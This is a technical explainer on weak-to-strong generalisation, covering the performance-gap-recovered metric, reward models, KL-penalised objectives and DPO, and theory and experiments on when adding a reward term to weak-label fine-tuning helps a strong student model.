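# Adding a reward-model term when a strong model is fine-tuned on a weak model's labels: when it helps and when it does not

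## Training a strong model on weak labels, and what a reward term adds

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable language model learns a task from a less capable model's labels and becomes better at it than the less capable model. A team at OpenAI named the effect in 2023 and built the experiment that most later work copies. In that experiment, the strong model usually outperforms the weak one but stays well short of what it achieves with correct labels. Researchers have tried many ways to close this gap. One family of methods adds a reward term to the training objective, so the strong model is trained both to match the weak labels and to produce responses that score highly under the reward. The reward can be the output of a model that rates responses, a loss based on comparisons between responses, or a quantity computed from how the weak model changed during its own training.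 Whether the extra term helps depends a great deal on the source of the reward, since a reward computed from the weak labels alone may contain no information that the labels lack.

### The experiment

Developers steer language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This requires people who can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when people cannot, for instance when an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could test this directly, so the team used a small model in place of the human.

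The design needs three models. The weak teacher is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune (train further on a particular task) using correct labels for half of the dataset. The teacher then labels the other half, making some mistakes. The strong student is a much larger pretrained model fine-tuned only on the teacher's labels. The strong ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels, and its score is an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

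On a yes-or-no task the teacher's label is usually a probability $q$ that the answer is yes. If the student's own probability is $p$, its loss on that example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Training on this loss alone is called naive fine-tuning. The loss is lowest when $p=q$, where the student matches the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce the teacher and perform no better.

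They argue that the large model gains because pretraining has already given it a good grasp of the task, so the teacher only has to indicate which task is wanted. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Theorists have since proposed more specific mechanisms, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups by the advantage they give the student: more capacity than the teacher, heavier regularisation, or a training run that stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors. The same paper studies students with none of these advantages. In its linear-regression setting, the student sees only a finite number of labelled inputs and cannot reproduce the teacher exactly from them.

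Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences between their experiment and human supervision of future models. Future models will have been trained extensively to predict human text, so they may easily copy human errors, whereas the strong models in the experiment had no comparable training on small models' outputs. The pretraining data also contained human-level performance on many of the test tasks, but superhuman performance would not be available in the data in the same way. Both differences probably make the experiment easier than the problem it represents.

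Later work mostly kept the design and changed the models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps. *Trust Functions* (2026) runs the experiment on open models, with teachers of 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters and students of up to 14 billion. It defines "weak" and "strong" simply by size.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

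$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels, which is the ceiling. A student that scores 70% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that scores 55% is worse than its teacher and has a PGR of −0.25. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones.

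PGR is unreliable when its denominator, the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling's, is very small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two responses people prefer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that pairs safer with less safe responses, their teacher (Qwen3-1.7B) scored 87.97% and the ceiling (Qwen3-8B) 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. One of their students scored 89.20%, which is 1.23 points above the teacher and gives a PGR of 1,537.5%. Both the teacher's and the ceiling's scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of more than 0.4 points. If the ceiling had scored 0.16 points lower, well within that noise, the same student's PGR would have been about −1,500%.

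PGR is misleading in less extreme cases too. When Le and colleagues trained the same Qwen student naively on two other preference datasets, the PGRs were similar, at −87.7% for HelpSteer3 and −89.1% for UltraFeedback, but the student lost 3.06 points of accuracy on HelpSteer3 and only 0.41 on UltraFeedback.

Even a large gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies noise in the PGR, though less than a small one does. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The reported figures imply a gap of about 21 points, and dividing by 0.21 multiplies every error by nearly five. When the teacher outscores the ceiling, the ratio is meaningless, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid. A PGR is therefore of little use without the teacher,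 student and ceiling scores.

PGR also doesn't account for the option of fine-tuning the strong model directly on the correct labels that trained the teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes dividing the excess error of the strong model fine-tuned on those few labels by the excess error of the weak-to-strong student. If the ratio is below 1, direct fine-tuning gave the lower error, so using a weak teacher wasted computing time, whatever the PGR.

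### What naive fine-tuning achieved

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, on three kinds of task. The results varied so much that a single figure would leave out most of what they found.

Results were best on 22 language benchmarks, which the team converted to yes-or-no questions on ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when fine-tuned on labels from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2. PGR rose with the size of both the student and the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%.

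On chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best move, PGR for a fixed teacher instead fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size and was near zero with the smallest teachers. In some cases, training on the weak labels made the student worse at chess than it was before fine-tuning, even where it still beat its teacher.

Results were poorest on the task closest to alignment practice, predicting human preferences on the data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. These figures come from one company's private dataset and 2023 models, and results on the same task vary with the data and models used. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, Le and colleagues found naive PGRs between 32% and 99% on three public datasets of helpfulness preferences,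 but their Qwen students performed worse than the teacher on three of six preference datasets.

Part of the shortfall comes from students copying their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which can only happen if some of the agreement is on wrong answers. On preference data with a large gap between the models, a student's true accuracy often rose at first and then began to drop before it had finished one pass through the training set. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR there and about 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires the correct labels that the set-up withholds. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, which the team had not expected. A second term could therefore help by pulling the student away from the teacher's mistakes, provided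 that it contains information that distinguishes mistakes from correct labels.

### Reward models, the KL penalty and DPO

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$ that is meant to say how good the response is. People find it hard to give such numbers consistently and easier to say which of two responses they prefer, so developers train reward models on comparisons. The link between comparisons and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

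$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a winning probability of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. For a dataset of preferred responses $y_w$ and rejected responses $y_l$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

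This loss depends only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of those rewards doesn't change the predicted preferences.

With a reward model in hand, one could train a language model to produce whatever scores highest. That tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, the trained model $\pi_\theta$ maximises

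$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the trained and reference models agree and grows as the trained model drifts from the reference. The penalty also keeps responses varied; without it, the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model hardly changes if $\beta$ is too high, but exploits flaws in the reward and loses existing abilities if $\beta$ is too low.

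The penalised problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

in which $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution reweights the reference model. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. At $\beta=1$ the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta=0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and a small error in the reward would have an equally drastic effect.

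Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last part depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The remaining part is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before training. Any language model that has gone through preference training has an implicit reward, whether or not anyone built a separate reward model.

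Write $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward of the model in training, that is, the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The KL penalty still applies, but implicitly through the reference model rather than as a separate term (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

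### The combined objective

These pieces fit a common template. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward term, built so that it is low when the student favours high-reward responses, and $\lambda$ is its weight. With a separate reward model, $\mathcal{R}$ is the KL-penalised objective with its sign reversed. With preference pairs it can be the DPO loss. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back naive fine-tuning. The two weights do different jobs: $\lambda$ sets the reward against the weak labels, and $\beta$ sets it against the reference model.

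"Reward-model regularisation" is a convenient name for a family of methods rather than a single algorithm. Many of them never explicitly add a reward term to the label loss. They fine-tune on labels or example responses first and then train on the reward, as in the usual DPO pipeline. The first stage still affects the second, because it produces the reference model that the student is kept close to.

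The reward can come from several sources, the simplest being the weak teacher's preferences. The teacher compares pairs of responses, and its preferences are used to train a reward model or directly in a DPO loss. Both terms of the objective then depend on the same weak model. If this helps, it is presumably because the teacher judges responses better than it writes them, or because the student learns a more consistent preference than the teacher's noisy judgments express.

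Zhu and colleagues compare a small model before and after preference training and use its implicit reward, $\log(\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{after}}/\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{before}})$, to train a larger model. Suppose preference training raises the small model's probability of giving some response from 1% to 2%. The small model would still rarely give that response, so a larger model trained to imitate its outputs would have few examples to learn from. But the log-ratio is positive, so it pushes the larger model towards the response.

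An independent check evaluates an answer without relying on the weak model's judgement. A program can compare the answer with a known solution, run a piece of code, or apply a rule. Zhu and colleagues use a rule in a toy summarisation task, where the reward is 0 for a summary whose length falls between 20 and 30 and −1 for any other. They train a 1.5-billion-parameter model against the rule by reinforcement learning, then train a 7-billion-parameter model on the change this produced in the smaller model. The rule is never applied directly to the larger model, but the information in the larger model's reward comes from it. A method that appears to use no independent check can therefore owe its gain to one used at an earlier stage.

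All of these rewards act on a student that writes text. In the preference experiments of Le and colleagues, the student is itself a reward model, which reads a response and returns a number. Their method, ANCHOR, has nearly the same formula as the methods above and is easy to confuse with them, but the term it adds to the loss on weak preferences is a regulariser that contains no reward. The term is $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the student's internal activations and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also adds a term without a reward, which strengthens the student's own predictions.

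The ChatGPT preference experiment resembles ANCHOR in this respect. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student predicted preferences and left out the reinforcement-learning step, in which a reward model is used to train a text-writing model. Their figure of roughly 10% therefore describes only the quality of a reward model trained on weak preferences.

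## What the added term changes in the objective, and when theory predicts a gain

A student that reproduced its teacher's labels perfectly would be no better than the teacher, so naive fine-tuning can produce a gain only if the student fails to reproduce some of those labels. Several theories describe when these failures occur mostly where the teacher is wrong. The theories also help predict the effect of a reward term, which changes which labels the student reproduces.

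### When disagreement with the teacher is a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. The student's pretrained layers stay fixed, and fine-tuning only chooses a simple function of the features that these layers produce. With error defined as the mean squared difference between two functions, they prove that

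$$\text{err}(\text{student},\text{truth})\le\text{err}(\text{teacher},\text{truth})-\text{err}(\text{student},\text{teacher}).$$

The last term is the misfit, the error that remains on the weak labels after the student has fitted them as well as it can. The student's error is therefore lower than its teacher's by at least the misfit.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the error between them. The trained student is the point in its set of available functions that is closest to the teacher. Suppose this set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Then the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the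 student to each of them.

For example, suppose each input is three fair coin flips $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. The truth is $u/2$ and the teacher predicts $2u+z+v$. The student's features include $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so its closest match to the teacher is $2u+z$. The teacher's error is $1.5^2+1+1=4.25$ and the student's is 3.25. The gain of 1 equals the misfit, because the student copied all of the teacher's answer except $v$, including the mistakes in $u$ and $z$.

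The result depends heavily on the student being able to represent the truth. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) use the same teacher and student with two other truths. If the truth is $u/2+v$, the teacher was right about $v$, and the student's error is 4.25 while the teacher's is 3.25. If the truth is $-u/2-v$, the teacher was wrong about $v$, and the student's error is 8.25 while the teacher's is 11.25. The misfit is 1 in both cases, and the inputs and both models' outputs are identical, so no reward computed from them could show whether training on the weak labels helps. Li and Cai prove that, in at least one of the two cases, any method without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student gained.

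Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with extra error terms, for limited data and for true functions that the student can represent only approximately. In their tests on molecules, a 12-layer pretrained student learned from two-layer teachers, and its gain closely tracked the misfit. On one dataset, the teacher's error minus the misfit correctly identified the best of eight students. But all eight students' true errors exceeded this difference (1.07 against 0.90 for the best), so the simple inequality overstated the gain. When the researchers gave the teacher the better features instead, the misfit measured how much worse the student did than the teacher.

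*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss, where the misfit is a KL divergence. This setting is closer to language models, which also train on cross-entropy. But the functions a language model can reach when every layer is fine-tuned don't form a convex set, so Charikar and colleagues' theorem is at best a guide to that kind of fine-tuning.

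The theorem doesn't include a reward term, but it implies a condition under which one helps. A student that minimises the label loss plus a penalty also minimises the label loss alone among all functions whose penalty is no higher than its own. If the penalty is convex, these functions still form a convex set, and the theorem applies as long as the true function is among them. The guaranteed gain is then at least as large as without the penalty, because a student with fewer functions to choose from fits the weak labels no better.

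In the coin-flip example with truth $u/2$, a heavy penalty on any use of $z$ turns the student into $2u$ and cuts its error from 3.25 to 2.25. If the truth is $u/2+z$, the same penalty raises its error from 2.25 to 3.25. The guarantee requires the truth to score at least as well under the reward as the trained student does. A large enough $\lambda$ can break this condition by pushing the student's reward above the truth's. This resembles over-optimisation, in which the score under an imperfect reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

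### Mistakes that are hard to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the gain in classification through similar inputs. The weak teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and leaves it unlabelled if the counts are equal. A student that counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, and it then learns nothing else. A student built on a pretrained sentence representation can't isolate the two words as easily.

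Their theorem needs two conditions. One is expansion, which roughly means that wrongly labelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. The other is robustness, which means that the student gives most reviews the same label as their neighbours. A robust student that copies a mistake on one review must also get its correctly labelled paraphrases wrong, and this raises its training loss. For a fully robust student that fits the weak labels well enough, the bound within one true class is

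$$\text{err}(\text{student},\text{truth})\le\text{err}(\text{student},\text{teacher})+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half, and $c$ measures expansion. With $c=0$ the bound only adds the student's disagreement with the teacher to the teacher's own errors. A larger $c$ allows the student to be more accurate than its teacher.

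Lang and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors. Among truly negative reviews, they estimated $c$ at 0.85. The rule was wrong on 11% of those it labelled, and the student was wrong on 4% in the worst of five training runs. Among truly positive reviews, $c$ was about 0.50, and the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on up to 35%. A tighter form of the bound gave 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, so the theory correctly indicated which class would improve. But estimating $c$ required correct labels, and neither the teacher nor the student generated text.

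In this setting, a reward term could help even without containing any correct answers, if it made the student label paraphrases alike. A reward model that relied on the words "incredible" and "horrible" would have the opposite effect, because it would favour a student that copies the rule.

### Limits of training on the weak labels

When a student is flexible enough to fit the teacher's errors, the misfit and the gain both disappear. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, prove how far naive fine-tuning falls short in such a case. They model a pretrained strong model as a mixture of several concepts, such as the personas it can adopt, and fine-tuning is meant to make it use only one. Each concept is a linear function of the input, and the concepts are orthogonal (they point in unrelated directions). The weak teacher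 uses the right concept but applies it with a systematic error.

Their version of naive fine-tuning fits the weak labels while keeping the student close to its starting point, with weight $\eta$ on staying close. If $b_w^2$ is the squared bias of the teacher and $b_0^2$ that of the starting student, the expected error is at least

$$\frac{b_w^2+\eta^2b_0^2}{(1+\eta)^2}.$$

Suppose both squared biases are 1. The bound is 1 at $\eta=0$, falls to 0.5 at $\eta=1$ and rises back towards 1 as $\eta$ grows. Adding more weak labels doesn't lower the bound, because both sources are biased and no average of them removes the error.

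The paper proposes refinement as a remedy. The strong model is given some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes new answers to the remaining questions, which are then used for fine-tuning. One experiment used Falcon-7B as the weak teacher to train GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. With pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. The weak labels only had to show which concept was wanted, because the strong model could supply the facts. Under the paper's assumptions, the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt.

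The theorem covers linear functions, but its predictions were also tested on language models. Naive fine-tuning on a weak model's solutions to mathematics problems often made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse than before fine-tuning, while fine-tuning on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined solutions.

The pirate task also gave a rough test of the weight $\eta$. The team trained GPT-4o-mini on two answers to each question, one from the weak teacher and one from GPT-4o-mini itself, which pulls the student towards its starting point. On a 100-question test with Llama-2-7B as the teacher, this student scored 7.92 out of 10 for content but only 2.38 for style, while refinement scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style. Staying close to the starting model preserved the student's knowledge but lost most of the style it was supposed to learn from the teacher.

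Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that naive fine-tuning and refinement both leave an error that unlimited data cannot remove when the desired behaviour can be a mixture of concepts. The strong model infers the concepts from flawed examples and confuses some with others. Another statistical procedure converges on the right answer, but they describe it as idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

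### Adding a reward to imitation of the teacher

For models that assign a probability to every response, as language models do, the effect of a reward can be worked out exactly. Take a single prompt. Let $w(y)$ be the weak teacher's probability of response $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the student's. The student maximises

$$J(\pi)=\lambda\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{w(y)}.$$

The second sum is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,w)$, which keeps the student close to the teacher and stands in for the label loss. Now define

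$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{w(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y w(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\lambda r(y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{w(y)}+\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels $w$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The $\log Z$ term does not depend on the student, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $J$ is highest there. The best student's distribution is the teacher's with each probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ and then rescaled. This is the solution given earlier for KL-penalised rewards, with the weak teacher as the reference model and $\lambda=1/\beta$.

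Suppose that the reward is only the log-probability of the same weak labels, $r(y)=\log w(y)$. The solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto w(y)^{1+\lambda}.$$

Raising every probability to the same power above 1 makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely, without changing their order. For example, a teacher might give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on one two-choice question and 0.4 on another. At $\lambda=1$, these become 0.84 and 0.31. A student that always gives its most likely answer still gets one right and one wrong, like its teacher. If it samples its answers instead, its average accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.58, but only because it is more confident in the answers the teacher already favored.

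Any other reward that increases with $w(y)$ also preserves the order. The same holds with the cross-entropy label loss from the combined objective, which measures KL in the opposite direction. The optimum is then $w(y)/(k-\lambda r(y))$, where the constant $k$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it increases with $w(y)$ if the reward does.

A change in the ranking must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. One possibility is the student's limited capacity. If the student cannot represent $\pi^*$, it learns an approximation, which may fail to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, as in the results of Charikar and colleagues and Lang and colleagues.

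The student's prior from pretraining can also change the ranking. Suppose the objective has no reward term but penalizes divergence from the teacher and from the student's starting probabilities $s(y)$, each with weight ½. The same derivation gives $\pi^*(y)\propto\sqrt{w(y)\,s(y)}$. If the teacher gives the right answer probability 0.4 and the student starts at 0.7, the student ends at about 0.56 and ranks the right answer first. Adding the reward $\log w(y)$ at $\lambda=1$ lowers that probability to 0.45. A reward that repeats the weak labels can therefore cancel a gain that came from the student's prior.

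The weak labels cover only the responses in the training set, but a reward model can also score responses that the student writes later. Scoring these new responses can help if the teacher judges responses better than it writes them. If its scores only follow its own probabilities, the ranking of responses stays the same. The only other possible source of a gain is information from outside the labels, such as the result of a program that checks the answer.

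These formulas describe the best possible student, and training may stop well short of it. They hold for one prompt at a time, so they also leave out what a student learns from one prompt and applies to another.

### The weak model's change as the reward

The result is different when the student stays close to its own starting model and its reward is the log-ratio that Zhu and colleagues use, $r(y)=\log\frac{w_1(y)}{w_0(y)}$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the weak model's probabilities before and after its training. With $s(y)$ in place of $w(y)$ in the KL penalty, the same steps give

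$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,s(y)\left(\frac{w_1(y)}{w_0(y)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

With only two possible answers, the formula is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of the right answer divided by that of the wrong one:

$$\text{new student odds}=\text{starting student odds}\times\left(\frac{\text{weak odds after}}{\text{weak odds before}}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the student initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5, and $\lambda=1$. If training raised the weak model's probability for that answer from 0.3 to 0.4, its odds rose from 0.43 to 0.67, a factor of 1.56. The student's odds then rise to 2.33 and its probability to 0.70. If training instead lowered the weak model's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, its odds fell from 1 to 0.67, so the student's odds fall to 1 and its probability to 0.50.

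Both weak models end at 0.4 and prefer the wrong answer. They would produce the same labels, and a student that imitated either one perfectly would also end at 0.4. The reward differs because it also depends on where the weak model began. A mistake that the weak model made before training and still makes to the same degree cancels in the ratio, so the reward passes on only the mistakes that the weak model acquired during training.

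In the ideal case, the weak model was trained on a reward $R$ with KL weight $\beta$ and reached the exact optimum. By the formula for KL-penalised rewards, $\log(w_1/w_0)$ then equals $R/\beta$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. At $\lambda=1$, the student therefore ends exactly where training it directly on $R$ with the same $\beta$ would have taken it.

A real weak model won't reach the exact optimum, and the log-ratio can exaggerate its errors. A response whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand receives a reward of 2.3, slightly more than one that rises from 10% to 90%. Small accidental changes to rare responses can therefore produce as much reward as real learning. The student's starting probabilities partly protect against this, but only for responses that are also unlikely under the student.

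### Gains from regularisation alone

A second term can improve the student even if it contains no information about the task. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Their teacher learns from $n$ noisy examples with $d$ random features each, then labels new inputs for the student. If the noise has variance $v$, the best penalty for the teacher is $vd/n$. One of their simulations uses 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, so the best penalty is 0.25.

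Whatever its own penalty, the student can be better than the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below the best value. In that case the teacher has fitted some of the noise, and the student's penalty can reduce that noise. If the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty makes it better than the teacher. If it has fewer, the penalty must fall within a certain range, and for some teachers no value works.

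The student can beat even the best-regularised teacher if its penalty is lighter in a direction that matches the target closely enough. Moniri and Hassani interpret that direction as something learned in pretraining, so here the student contributes information about the task. Their proofs and simulations use random Gaussian inputs rather than language models, so the exact thresholds don't carry over to them, but the warning for experiments still applies. A reward term that beats naive fine-tuning may do no more than an ordinary penalty or earlier stopping would. Showing that the reward itself supplies information requires a comparison with a student whose ordinary regularisation is equally well tuned.

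### Recovering pretrained features in reward learning

Moniri and Hassani also analyse a small neural network after one step of training. The student learns an easy, task-specific feature from the teacher and keeps a harder feature from pretraining that the teacher could not learn. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to many training steps, with a strong model learning to predict rewards.

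In Awano and Suzuki's model, the true reward is a sum of contributions from several tasks, and each contribution depends on the input only through one direction, the feature for that task. Pretraining gives the strong model, for each feature, a subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains the right direction, out of $d$ dimensions in total. The weak model specialises in one task and has almost found its direction. The strong model generates inputs that lie mostly in the relevant subspace, has the weak model score them, and trains on a transformed version of the scores. Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong model then finds the right direction with a number of samples that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and doesn't depend on $d$. The gain in efficiency comes from the new samples and the strong model's prior together, since the prior determines which inputs the weak model scores.

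The theorem only guarantees that the student's error falls to a limit set by the weak model's errors and the share of generated inputs that belong to other tasks. It therefore doesn't show that the student outperforms its teacher on the teacher's own task, which is what PGR measures. Awano and Suzuki instead prove that the student learns the new feature while keeping its features for other tasks, which the teacher never had.

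Awano and Suzuki contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy labels from the true reward for the task, using inputs spread over all $d$ dimensions. They ran a simulation with two related tasks, 1,024 dimensions and 128-dimensional subspaces. After 10,000 steps, the weakly supervised student's well-initialised neurons for the target task had an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction (1 is a perfect match), and its neurons for the other task stayed at about 1.0 with theirs. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had turned towards the target direction, with an alignment of about 0.8. The two procedures differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, so this doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. Awano and Suzuki also expect that other fine-tuning algorithms with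 explicit regularisation could avoid this forgetting of the other task.

The analysis covers two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and rewards that are the same for a feature value and its negative. It shows which features the student's first layer learns, but not whether the second layer combines them into accurate rewards. Training the second layer on the weak model's scores would drive the weights for the other tasks to zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising changes in the second layer's weights from their starting values, and compare this to the KL penalty in language-model training.

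## How good a reward model learned from weak preferences is

A reward term that uses a model trained on the weak teacher's preferences can help only as far as that model can tell better responses from worse ones. On response pairs like those in its training data, a strong model trained this way is often almost as accurate as one trained on correct labels. Its accuracy usually drops by several points on other kinds of pairs, and most of that drop would occur even with correct labels.

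### From weak labels to reward scores

Burns and colleagues start with a dataset of response pairs in which people have marked the response they prefer. These marks are the gold labels. As in their other experiments, they train the weak teacher on half of the data and have it label the rest. To turn a language model into a reward model, they replace its last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number for each response.

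Suppose the teacher scores one response 1.2 and the other 0.7. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference of 0.5 into a 62% probability that the first response is better, and this probability is the weak label. The strong student, a larger model with the same kind of last layer, learns to give scores whose difference produces the same probability. The student is then tested against gold labels on new pairs. It is right about a pair if it gives the higher score to the response people preferred, and guessing would be right half the time.

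A reward model with good pairwise accuracy can still often fail to pick the best of several responses. Le and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback by having their reward models choose among four responses to each prompt. A Llama student trained naively on weak UltraFeedback labels was right on 76.4% of pairs but chose the best of the four only 53.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A student trained on weak labels from another dataset, HelpSteer3, was right on 69.6% of pairs and chose the best response 45.2% of the time. Among models trained on the same dataset, those with higher pairwise accuracy also chose the best response more often.

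Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the two scores are. A correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 3, but a language model trained to maximise the reward responds very differently to the two. The accuracies below are therefore an optimistic guide to how useful a reward term would be. Further training can also exploit flaws in the reward, and these tests don't measure that.

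### Generative fine-tuning

Naive training recovered only about 10% of the gap on OpenAI's ChatGPT preference data in 2023. Burns and colleagues suspected that the strong model's internal representation of response quality was not prominent enough for the weak labels to bring it out. Earlier research had found that a language model trained further on online reviews, without sentiment labels, came to represent sentiment prominently. Burns and colleagues tried the same approach with preferences.

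Before training the strong model on the weak labels, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the comparison data. They used every response, including those people ranked worst, and ignored the preferences, so this step gave the model no direct information about the gold labels. It could still help indirectly, because people or stronger models had written some of the responses. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting responses only from weaker models in future experiments.

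The extra generative fine-tuning also improved models trained on gold labels, so comparing the new student with the old ceiling would have overstated the gain in weak-to-strong learning. The team gave the ceiling model the same fine-tuning, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

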